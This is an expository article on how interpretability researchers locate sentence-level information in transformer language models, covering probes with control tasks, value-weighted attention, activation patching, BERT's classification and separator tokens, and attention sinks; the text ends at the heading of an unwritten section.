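# Where transformer language models store and aggregate sentence-level information

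## Positions, layers and the three ways of looking for information

Almost all current language models, including the GPT, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes text as a sequence of short pieces and computes a separate vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each piece at each stage of processing. Some facts are about a single piece, such as whether a word is a plural noun, while others are about a whole sentence, such as its length, sentiment, truth or exact wording. A model could store a fact about a whole sentence at one place in the text, at several, or spread across all of them.

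Researchers have three main ways of finding out where a model stores a fact about a sentence. They can train a small classifier to predict the fact from the vector at one place (probing). They can measure how much each place draws from the others (attention analysis). They can also copy a vector from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes (activation patching). These methods establish different things, and their results are easy to confuse.

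### Tokens, positions and layers

A language model receives text as tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rarer word several, and punctuation marks have tokens too. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the language model Llama-2-7b receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these tokens means "north" or "east", so the model has to combine them to represent the word. Representing a sentence poses the same problem on a larger scale.

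Each token occupies a position in the sequence, and each position has its own vector, or hidden state, after every layer. It helps to picture a grid with positions along one side and layers along the other. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

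The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. The term $m$ comes from an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Each layer adds its output to what is already there, and researchers call the running sum at a position the residual stream. The starting vector $h_i^{(0)}$ encodes only which token it is and, in the GPT models that Meng and colleagues studied, its place in the sequence. To predict the next token, the model decodes only one cell of the grid, the last position after the last layer. Information from an early word has to reach that cell to affect the prediction, and only attention can move it between positions.

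A layer contains many attention heads, each with its own learned weights. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as a weighted sum,

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

where the value vector $v_j$ is a linear function of the hidden state at position $j$, and the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

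The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Models that generate text from left to right have this mask. A bidirectional encoder such as BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, does not have it. Its sum runs over the whole input, so even in the first layer any position can collect information from every word.

Under a causal mask the options are narrower. In "The linguist will see the student." the position of "linguist" can never hold anything about the student who comes later. The last token of the sentence, here the full stop, is the first position that can hold the whole of it. Feucht and colleagues make the same point about names: a model cannot attach Seattle to "Space" before it has reached "Needle", because "Space" might equally begin "Space Jam". (They note that the rule is loose. After "The Eiff" a model may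 not need the rest.)

The full stop doesn't necessarily hold a summary of the sentence, because a token in the next sentence can attend directly to "linguist", "see" and "student" in any layer and combine the relevant information then. The mask determines only the earliest position at which a summary could exist. Whether training produces one there has to be tested by experiment.

### Probes and their controls

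A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the hidden states of a model whose own weights stay fixed. The linear form, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared with more complicated ones, is

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

The matrix $A$ turns the hidden state $h$ into one score per possible label, $b$ shifts the scores, and the softmax turns them into probabilities. With only two labels, a single score is enough. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, 2 and −1, and a trained probe for positive sentiment has weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a shift of −1. The score is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. To search for the sentiment of a sentence, a researcher would train one such probe for each position and layer and compare the probes' accuracy on new texts.

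However, a probe can reach high accuracy either because the hidden state encodes the property or because the probe learned the task itself from something else in the vector, such as the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang separated these explanations with a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech out of 45 and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can solve this task only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

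A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became widespread, predicted real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and randomly assigned ones with 71.2%. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so almost any labelling would have appeared to be encoded in ELMo if tested with that probe. Comparing results with those on random labels can also reverse a conclusion about which layer best encodes parts of speech. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

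A control helps only to the extent that the researcher has correctly guessed which shortcut the probe could use. For a property of a whole sentence, the most obvious shortcut is often the position itself. For example, if a model's starting vectors encode position, a probe on the full stop of an opening sentence could read off the sentence's length before the first layer, when no information has moved between positions.

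*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a shortcut of this type. Its probes predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning will succeed when patched. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could predict success partly from position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes on the main layers did better than this second control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. This is decent evidence that the probes detected more than position.

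The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a probe's high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. Even on that reading, high selectivity is evidence only that the property is encoded, not that any later step of the model uses it.

A probe that fails to recover the wording of a phrase could also miss that the position still carries the phrase's meaning. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict a token and its neighbours from one hidden state. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers for the preceding tokens and even for the current one. Other tokens showed no such drop. They interpret this as a sign that the model overwrites the separate tokens while forming a representation of the film.

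### Attention, weighted by what it carries

Attention weights alone don't show how much each position contributes to a head's output, because the head adds up weighted vectors, and a large weight on a very short vector adds little. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector after the head's output transformation. Suppose a position gives weight 0.8 to a comma whose vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.2 to a noun whose vector has length 2.0. The comma contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the noun contributes 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40, five times as much, although the comma's weight is four times the noun's. Positions that receive much attention but contribute little in this way are called attention sinks.

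Vector lengths vary enough in practice for this to matter. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT, the standard deviation of the lengths within a head averaged 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about thirteen times as long as the shortest.

The direction of the value vectors also matters. If the comma's vector in the example points exactly opposite to the noun's, it reduces the length of the output to 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32. Cunningham and Cirone measure this with a contribution weight, which is the attention weight times the value vector's length relative to the output's, times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The contribution weight is 0.40 / 0.32 = 1.25 for the noun and −0.08 / 0.32 = −0.25 for the comma. Contribution weights add up to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative.

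Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on four models of seven to eight billion parameters. They ranked tokens by it and by three simpler measures, set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the models became at predicting text. They excluded sinks because removing those does disproportionate damage. Removing tokens with a high contribution weight did the most harm, and raw attention weights were the least reliable guide of the four. In Llama-3.1-8B, the raw weight accounted for about 45% of the variation in contribution among tokens after the first, while weight and direction together accounted for 83%.

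*When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) points the same way with a different kind of experiment. It compares a run in which retrieved text supports the right answer with one in which the text conflicts with it, and moves attention weights and value vectors between the runs separately. Moving the value vectors alone recovered 64.8% to 82.6% of the full effect, while moving the weights recovered much less. Two runs can have similar attention maps and still pass on quite different content.

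Attention weights, even after reweighting, also don't show whether a position holds sentence-level information. When a head attends to a full stop in layer 20, the full stop's hidden state might contain a summary of the sentence or little more than the punctuation mark. Attention analysis can show that the head draws heavily on the full stop, but a probe is needed to identify what the hidden state contains, and an intervention is needed to test whether that content affects the answer.

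### Patching, and what a score of 0.75 means

Activation patching, also known as interchange intervention, needs two prompts with different answers and three runs of the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. In the first run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher stores its hidden states. In the second, the model processes the corrupted prompt. The third run repeats the second, but the researcher replaces one hidden state with its stored clean version. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

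The usual yardstick is the logit difference, here the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda scale the effect of a patch so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the patch has closed (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75 of the gap between the two runs. Repeating the patch and this calculation for every position and layer fills in the grid.

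*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) argues for using scores rather than the probability of "Paris", because layers add to the residual stream and scores are close to linear in that sum, while probabilities are not. A component that adds 2 to a score may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

The logit difference can also mislead. Suppose, with the same numbers, that a patch wrecks the computation and leaves "Paris" and "Rome" with equal scores. The logit difference is then 0, and the formula gives (0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25, which looks like a 25% recovery even though the patch recovered nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the scores of the individual answers for this reason.

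How the prompt is corrupted also affects the results. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens instead of swapping in another subject. Zhang and Nanda compared the two procedures on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and found that noise produced peaks in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as those from swapping. They suspect that noise pushes the model outside the range of inputs it normally handles, and they recommend the swap.

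Ablation raises the same worry. It overwrites a state with zeros or with an average, and needs no second prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for patching reward models, classes zero ablation as outside the normal distribution by construction. If a model fails after a researcher zeroes the vector at a full stop, it may fail partly because the zero vector is unlike the vectors it normally processes.

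### Decodable, necessary, sufficient

Three claims about a position are now available.

- The information is decodable there: a probe with a suitable control can predict it from the hidden state.
- The position is sufficient: copying its clean state into the corrupted run restores the clean answer.
- The position is necessary: copying its corrupted state into the clean run breaks the clean answer.

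None of the three implies either of the others. Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish decodability from use in *Where's the Plan?*, a study of rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the line break, but in all but one of the models they tested, patching the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme. They suggest that such a gap can arise because a position that attends strongly to the rhyme word picks up the word's content whether or not any later computation uses it from there. A model can also use information that a linear probe misses because the information is encoded nonlinearly.

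When information is spread over several positions, a position can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates, and their argument also applies to positions. Suppose a model stores the sentiment of a sentence twice, at a comma and at the full stop, and later layers can use either copy. Restoring either copy in the corrupted run recovers the answer, so each is sufficient. Corrupting only one copy in the clean run has no effect, so neither is necessary, and a researcher who ran only that version would wrongly conclude that the sentiment is stored elsewhere. If instead half of the needed information is at the comma and half at the full stop, corrupting either position breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not recover it, so each position is necessary but not sufficient.

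A search that patches one position at a time, in one direction, can miss a distributed representation completely. Patching in both directions and patching groups of positions together reduce this risk but don't remove it, because other components sometimes take over when one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) adds a more general limit. The effect measured at a single attention head does not generally predict what that head will do after another part of the circuit changes, because the two may interact.

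### The two positions that matter by construction

Part of every patching grid is fixed in advance. If two prompts differ in a single token, the vectors entering the first layer differ only at that token's position. Copying the clean vector at that position into the corrupted run reproduces the clean run, for a score of exactly 1, while copying any other vector changes nothing. After the last layer, copying the state at the final position gives a score of 1 and copying any other state gives 0, because the model decodes only the final position.

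| Position patched | Before the first layer | In the layers between | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the differing word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The differing word | 1 | depends on the model | 0 |
| Between that word and the final position | 0 | depends on the model | 0 |
| The final position | 0 | depends on the model | 1 |

(The zeros in the top row assume a causal mask, under which nothing flows back to earlier tokens.)

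Patching will therefore show a strong effect at the differing word in early layers and at the final position in late layers however the model handles the sentence, so these two effects are not evidence of how it does this. If the final position attends directly to the word, the effect moves from the word to the final position and appears nowhere else. If the model first gathers the sentence's information at a full stop, patching the full stop in the middle layers will change the answer. Only the third row of the table can provide evidence for a summary position.

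Even an effect in that row is limited evidence, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. If only the subject differs, an effect at the full stop shows that information about the subject passes through that position. Showing that the full stop holds information about the whole sentence would require varying the verb and the object too, and finding an effect at the same position each time.

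Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to all the tokens of the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They found two sites where restoring a single hidden state helped. One was the last position in the last layers, which they called unsurprising. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring one state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. This second site, a summary position for the name, is informative because a subject such as "The Space Needle" covers several tokens, all of them corrupted, and nothing in the architecture requires one of them to carry so much of the information in the middle of the network.

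The causal mask cannot fully explain this early site, even though it makes the last token of a name the first that can attend to the whole name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early site in LLaDA and Dream, two models trained without a causal mask. Dream is weaker evidence because its training started from the weights of Qwen, which has a causal mask.

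An experiment on whole sentences illustrates the forced parts of the grid. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, gave OLMo-2-13B prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the right continuation is "linguist". A second prompt differed only in having "actor" in place of "linguist". They copied one hidden state at a time from the linguist run into the actor run, at 14 token positions and in every layer, and measured how far the output moved towards "linguist". Copying the state moved the output at the subject position in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

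Both ends of that shift follow from the table. The model itself determines the depth at which the change happens and whether the information is held at any position in between. Direct attention from the final token to the word "linguist" would produce the shift that Zhang and McCoy describe, so the shift by itself is no evidence that OLMo-2-13B summarises the first sentence at its full stop. It is also not much evidence against summaries in general, because the task depends on a single word, which a model can look up without representing the whole sentence.

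The same study also contains a clear case of information that can be decoded but has no effect on a later answer. Zhang and McCoy trained linear probes on the full stop of sentences like "the linguist will see the student." In all three language models they tested, including OLMo-2-13B, the probes identified which of 77 occupations was the subject with high accuracy. But the probes used the full stop's hidden state after the last layer, which later positions cannot access because no attention layer follows. Patching that state would therefore have no effect on predictions at later positions. The full stop can serve as a summary only if the information is present there at an earlier layer and later positions take it from there.

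## BERT's classification token, separator and average over tokens

BERT has a summary position by design. Its input includes a classification token that stands for no word, and training uses that token's hidden state to predict a property of the whole input. Newer encoders outperform BERT, but it is a good first case because researchers have compared this token's hidden state with those of the other tokens in some detail.

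### A position reserved for the whole input

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) places a classification token, CLS, at the start of every input and a separator token, SEP, after each text in it. A pair of paragraphs becomes CLS, the first paragraph, SEP, the second paragraph, SEP. The starting vector at each position is the sum of three vectors, which encode the token, its place in the sequence, and whether it belongs to the first or the second text. For CLS, all three are the same in every input, so anything a probe can decode there about a particular sentence must have arrived through attention. The starting vector for SEP varies with the length of the text before it, so it can carry information about that length without attention.

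BERT was trained on two tasks. In the first, it predicted 15% of the tokens, each from the hidden state at that token's own position. This task gives CLS no particular role. In the second, next-sentence prediction, the input held two texts. Half the time the second text followed the first in the source, and half the time it came from a random place in the corpus. A classifier predicted which was the case using only the final hidden state of CLS, and it was right 97% to 98% of the time.

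In next-sentence prediction, a random passage will usually have a different topic from the first text, so a rough comparison of topics may often be enough. High accuracy therefore doesn't require a full summary of either text. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that the second text seems to contribute more to CLS than the first, and argues that most of the context should come from around the SEP where the first text ends and the second begins.

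To use BERT for a task such as sentiment classification, a researcher adds one layer of weights on top of the final CLS state and continues training the whole model on labelled examples. This fine-tuning can make CLS hold whatever information the task needs. Devlin and colleagues describe the CLS state as an aggregate representation of the input in this setting, but warn in a footnote that it is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning".

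Many people used the CLS state without fine-tuning anyway, largely to save computation. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) calculate in *Sentence-BERT* that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences by feeding each pair to BERT takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours on one graphics processor. With one vector per sentence, it takes 10,000 runs and a quick comparison of the vectors, about five seconds in all. The two obvious candidates for that vector were the CLS state and the average of all the output states. A popular software package offered both, but Reimers and Gurevych knew of no earlier study that had checked whether either worked.

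### CLS against the average

Reimers and Gurevych used seven datasets in which people had rated how closely two sentences are related. They compared the ratings with the cosine similarity of the sentence vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The CLS vector had an average rank correlation of only 29.19, where 100 is perfect agreement, and the average over tokens reached 54.81. Both scored lower than averages of GloVe vectors, which reached 61.32. GloVe is an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

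A second experiment shows that CLS does contain substantial information about the sentence. When Reimers and Gurevych trained a simple classifier on the same vectors for seven tasks, including sentiment and question type, the gap almost disappeared.

| Setting | Average over tokens | CLS |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, cosine similarity (correlation) | 54.81 | 29.19 |
| No fine-tuning, trained classifier (accuracy, %) | 84.94 | 84.66 |
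| Fine-tuned on labelled sentence pairs, cosine similarity (correlation) | 80.78 | 79.80 |
| Fine-tuned on similarity ratings, cosine similarity (correlation) | 87.44 | 86.62 |

They attribute this to cosine similarity giving every entry of the vector the same importance, while a classifier can learn which entries matter. Suppose two sentences with opposite sentiment have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, because the shared first entry is much larger than the second. A classifier can still separate them by using only the second entry. So the low score of CLS in the first row mostly reflects how BERT arranges the information, and only the second row is evidence of how much information CLS contains.

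The last two rows come from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that Reimers and Gurevych fine-tuned to make cosine similarity meaningful. For the third row, they ran each sentence of a pair through the same network and reduced the output to one vector per sentence, $u$ and $v$. A classifier received $u$, $v$ and the entry-by-entry difference $|u - v|$, and was trained to predict whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or neither. After this training, CLS scored within one point of the average over tokens. Taking the largest value in each entry across tokens did about as well here (79.07) but much worse after training on similarity ratings (69.92). With suitable training, a single position can therefore serve nearly as well as the average of all of them, although this doesn't show where BERT puts the information by default.

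*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compared the average over tokens, the CLS vector and the vector of one randomly chosen token in four models of the BERT family. In two of them, DeBERTa and Electra, the CLS vector was almost perpendicular to the average, yet linear probes on the two vectors scored about equally well across a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks.

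Nastase and Merlo built 4,004 sentences from 14 patterns of noun, prepositional and verb phrases, and trained a small network to compress a sentence's vector to five numbers and match it with another sentence of the same pattern. Surprisingly, a random token's vector worked very well in BERT and Electra, even better than CLS, but it failed in DeBERTa. A network trained on one kind of vector also worked on the others, which suggests that CLS, the average and the random token all encode the pattern in the same way. But on the benchmark's tasks about word forms, syntax and meaning, Electra's random token did much worse than its average or CLS. Only some sentence-level facts therefore seem to be available almost everywhere in an encoder.

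Most encoders since BERT have kept the CLS token but dropped next-sentence prediction, the task that trained it. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, removed the task from their encoder ModernBERT because it added overhead without improving performance. They kept CLS and SEP for compatibility with software written for BERT, but CLS has no training task of its own until fine-tuning.

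Developers usually fine-tune with either the average or CLS as the sentence vector, according to *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy* (2025). *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) compares encoders and generative models that all use the average, with contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls CLS a suboptimal bottleneck because it discards information in other tokens and earlier layers.

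Multi-vector search avoids the bottleneck by keeping one vector for every token of a document. It matches each query token with the most similar document token and adds up the similarities. Warner and colleagues tested the original BERT both ways on a standard set of search tasks. It scored 38.9 with one vector per document and 49.0 with one per token. Only the multi-vector version learned from a teacher model's scores, however, so the number of vectors probably accounts for only part of the gap.

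### Different properties at different tokens

An average works as a sentence vector whether the information is spread evenly or concentrated in a few tokens. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) investigates which is the case, using five tasks from SentEval, a collection of sentence-level tests with 100,000 training examples each. The tasks are to identify the sentence's length in words, the tense of its main verb, whether its object is singular or plural, whether two adjacent words are swapped, and whether two clauses joined by "and" or "but" are swapped.

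For every layer of BERT, Mohebbi and colleagues compared the accuracy of a probe trained on the average hidden state of all tokens except CLS with that of a probe on CLS alone. The average did better or about as well in nearly every comparison. Its lead was widest on sentence length, where it was 31 points ahead in the seventh layer. The exception was the swapped-clause task, where CLS was ahead by one to four points from the eighth layer on. That would fit CLS's training, since next-sentence prediction also involves judging whether one stretch of text plausibly follows another, but the margin is too small to conclude much from.

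To see which tokens the probe relied on, Mohebbi and colleagues gave each one an attribution score. For the token at position $i$ it is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{\text{avg}}} \cdot h_i,$$

where $y$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer, $h_{\text{avg}}$ is the averaged vector and $h_i$ is the token's own hidden state. The first factor, the gradient, records how much $y$ would change if each entry of the average rose slightly. It is the same for every token in the sentence. The score therefore depends on how far the token's own vector points in the direction that raises $y$. Suppose the gradient is (0.2, −0.1). A SEP state of (3, −2) scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and a state of (1, 1) at "the" scores 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. In this example SEP contributes eight times as much to the probe's answer.

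The tokens with high scores turned out to differ from task to task.

| Property | Accuracy, first layer | Best accuracy | Accuracy, last layer | Tokens with high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.44 | SEP and the full stop, in higher layers |
| Tense of the main verb | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | the endings "-ed" and "-s" |
| Number of the object | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | "a", "an" and the ending "-s" |
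| Two adjacent words swapped | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.89 | the swapped words |
| Two clauses swapped | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.72 | "and" and "but" |

Sentence length is the only property in the table about which BERT loses much information. In the first layer, the probe can estimate length without a summary of the sentence, because BERT adds a position vector to every token and the average of these vectors depends on how many tokens there are. This positional information fades in later layers. Mohebbi and colleagues found that SEP and the full stop retain some of it, while frequent words such as "the" and "and" do not. This could mean that the closing tokens store a summary of the sentence, but SEP may only be retaining its own position, which length probes are prone to use as a shortcut.

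The swapped words are better evidence that BERT computes information, because nothing in the starting vectors marks two words as being in the wrong order. Probe accuracy rose from near chance in the first layer to 0.91 in the seventh. Attribution scores concentrated on the swapped words in the altered sentences, but the same words didn't stand out in the original sentences. Mohebbi and colleagues also compared each word's hidden state before and after the swap, which requires no probe. The states of the swapped words changed much more than those of other words, and the size of the change tracked probe accuracy across layers.

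A change of neighbours could explain part of this. Swapping two words changes their immediate neighbours more than those of other words, so their hidden states would change even in a model that could not recognise a mistake. Similarly, when "the glass broke and i cut myself" becomes "i cut myself and the glass broke", the word "and" has new neighbours on both sides, while most other words keep theirs. The size of the change alone is therefore weak evidence that the model recognises the mistake. The probe's success is stronger evidence, because the probe had to distinguish altered from unaltered sentences that it had not seen in training.

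As a control, Mohebbi and colleagues retrained the probes on a tenth of the data. The new attribution scores correlated fairly well with the old ones, averaging 0.60 to 0.84 across layers depending on the task. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one probe's training, but the control would not reveal a shortcut such as position, which a probe can learn from little data. The published rankings also include only tokens that occur more than 128 times in the test sentences, which favours full stops and endings over rare content words.

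Even with these reservations, the results suggest that no single position holds everything about a sentence. Probing only the full stop would reveal some information about length but could miss two swapped words in the middle. The average does well because it includes whichever token carries the property. These experiments don't test whether BERT uses the information from those tokens in its own predictions.

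BERT also has no causal mask, so when "at the" is changed to "the at", the vectors of both swapped words can encode the error, whereas with a causal mask only the second of the two could.

### Heavy attention to the separator

If a model gathered a sentence's information at one token, other tokens would have to attend to that token to use it. BERT's attention maps seem to show this pattern. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) recorded the weights in all 144 of BERT's attention heads on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to SEP. If attention were spread evenly, the two SEP tokens in a passage of about 128 tokens would receive about 1/64 of it. Heads in the early layers often attended heavily to CLS, and heads in the last layers attended heavily to full stops and commas.

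Clark and colleagues rejected the explanation that SEP collects information about its text, which other heads then read. SEP would have to attend broadly over the text to build up a summary, but it gave more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other SEP.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to SEP is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. In one head of the eighth layer, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, picking out the right verb 87% of the time. Words that are not nouns have no such verb, and in this head they mostly attend to SEP. They then measured how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's loss on the fill-in task. Attention to SEP becomes high at layer 5, and from that layer on, small changes in it made almost no difference to the loss.

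SEP attends almost only to itself and the other SEP, which also helps to explain how it can retain information about its position into the higher layers. It takes in little from the words of the text, so it loses less of its original position vector.

CLS behaves differently in the last layer, where its attention is spread as widely as if it gave equal weight to about 49 tokens. Clark and colleagues connect this with next-sentence prediction, for which CLS has to gather information from the whole input. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) adds that after fine-tuning, CLS and SEP both receive a lot of attention, though how much depends on the task.

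If the no-op explanation is right, SEP must contribute little despite its large attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on the same Wikipedia data with their measure, attention weight times the length of the value vector. The contributions of CLS, SEP, full stops and commas were all generally small. For SEP, large weights tended to go with short vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out.

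The cancellation is much weaker for full stops and commas, at −0.25, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT gives short vectors to frequent words in general, and the full stop and the comma are the second and third most frequent entries in its vocabulary. Frequency, rather than acting as a sink, may therefore partly explain why punctuation contributes little. The evidence that SEP is a sink is good, but for punctuation the same data support only the weaker claim that its average contribution is small.

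### Why attention collects at the first token

In models that generate text, the main sink is usually the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. The figure was still 91% when the input was a string of random tokens, so the sink depends little on the content of the text.

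Their explanation starts from the fact that a head's attention weights must add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, and it affects the head's output least at a position whose value vector is very short. In Llama-3-8B, the first token has unusually short value vectors, and its key points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, so it receives high attention weights.

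Gu and colleagues tested this by training small models from scratch. In one version they gave every head an extra slot with a learned key and a value vector fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing. The sink moved from the first token to this slot, and the model predicted text just as well. In another version they removed the rule that attention weights add up to 1. In models with a billion parameters, the share of sink heads then fell from 45% to about 2%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

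This explains how sinks can form but not what a deep model gains from having so many idle heads. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer mixes information from different positions, and after many layers the hidden states could become too similar to tell apart. Attending to a sink leaves a token's hidden state almost unchanged, which slows the mixing.

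Changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to the model Gemma 7B affected the hidden states of other tokens. The effect spread much further when the marker that normally starts the prompt was removed.

If this is right, models should rely on sinks more when they learn from longer texts or have more layers. Both predictions held. Among small models that Barbero and colleagues trained, those trained on only 128 tokens at a time developed practically no sinks, and the share of sink heads rose with the length of the training texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of sink heads, measured with a stricter threshold of 0.8, was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. The Llama models also differ in ways other than depth, so their result is harder to interpret than the one for text length.

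The two explanations are compatible. On this account, a model needs its heads to be able to contribute nothing. A sink makes this possible when attention weights must add up to 1, and without that rule a head can set all its weights close to zero. Newer designs try to build in an alternative, with mixed success. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a learned sink tested in every head absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others.

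The first token also shows that a token can receive heavy attention without holding a summary of the text. Under a causal mask, it can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same whatever text follows. Yet in a typical prompt to the largest Llama 3.1 model, almost 80% of the attention goes to the start marker in this position. In models without a causal mask, attention sinks can form elsewhere. BERT's are at SEP, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which can fill in text in any order, they often fall on blank spaces and on tokens still to be filled in.

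A sink can still affect a model's output, though. Cunningham and Cirone found that its value vectors tend to point away from those of content tokens, so attention to the sink partly cancels weak contributions from elsewhere. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that process sound and images, describes the sink's contribution as a shared bias, a similar vector added at all positions. Results from the small models with an empty slot suggest that neither effect is essential for predicting text. Losing either one could still make a model worse when a researcher removes its sink, so a drop in performance would not show that the sink had held a summary.

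### A sink in one head and a carrier in another

A full stop comes after its sentence, so unlike the first token, it could hold a summary of that sentence. Gu and colleagues note that earlier studies found sinks at full stops and line breaks too. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) argues that punctuation often gathers information from the preceding tokens, so it can't always serve as a pure sink.

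A full stop can contribute little on average and still pass on information about the sentence, because each head computes value vectors with its own weights. Suppose the hidden state at a full stop has the entry 2 for the sentiment of the sentence and 5 for being a full stop. A head that multiplies both entries by 0.01 can put most of its attention on the full stop and take almost nothing from it. Another head might multiply the first entry by 1 and the second by 0, which passes on the sentiment in full. If 143 of BERT's heads were like the first and one were like the second, the full stop's average contribution would be tiny, but the sentiment would still reach later layers through that one head. Averages over heads, like those of Kobayashi and colleagues, can't rule this out.

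Attention maps also cannot show whether the model stores information in an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts two views of the sink, as an empty position that idle heads attend to and as a place where the model stores information for later, and points out that both predict the same pattern of attention.

*BOS Summary* (2026) removes the causal mask for the first token only while the model reads the prompt, so that this token can attend to everything after it, as BERT's classification token does. The change adds no parameters, and it improved reasoning about text and images in several models. Other tokens already attend heavily to the first position, so the information it gathers can reach them immediately.

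Clark and colleagues' check is a reasonable start for an ordinary full stop, since a position that summarises a sentence must attend to that sentence in some earlier layer. Patching the full stop's activations between a positive and a negative sentence would be more decisive, because a change in the model's answer would mean that at least one later head was using the full stop as more than an attention sink.

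## Sentiment and truth at commas and full stops

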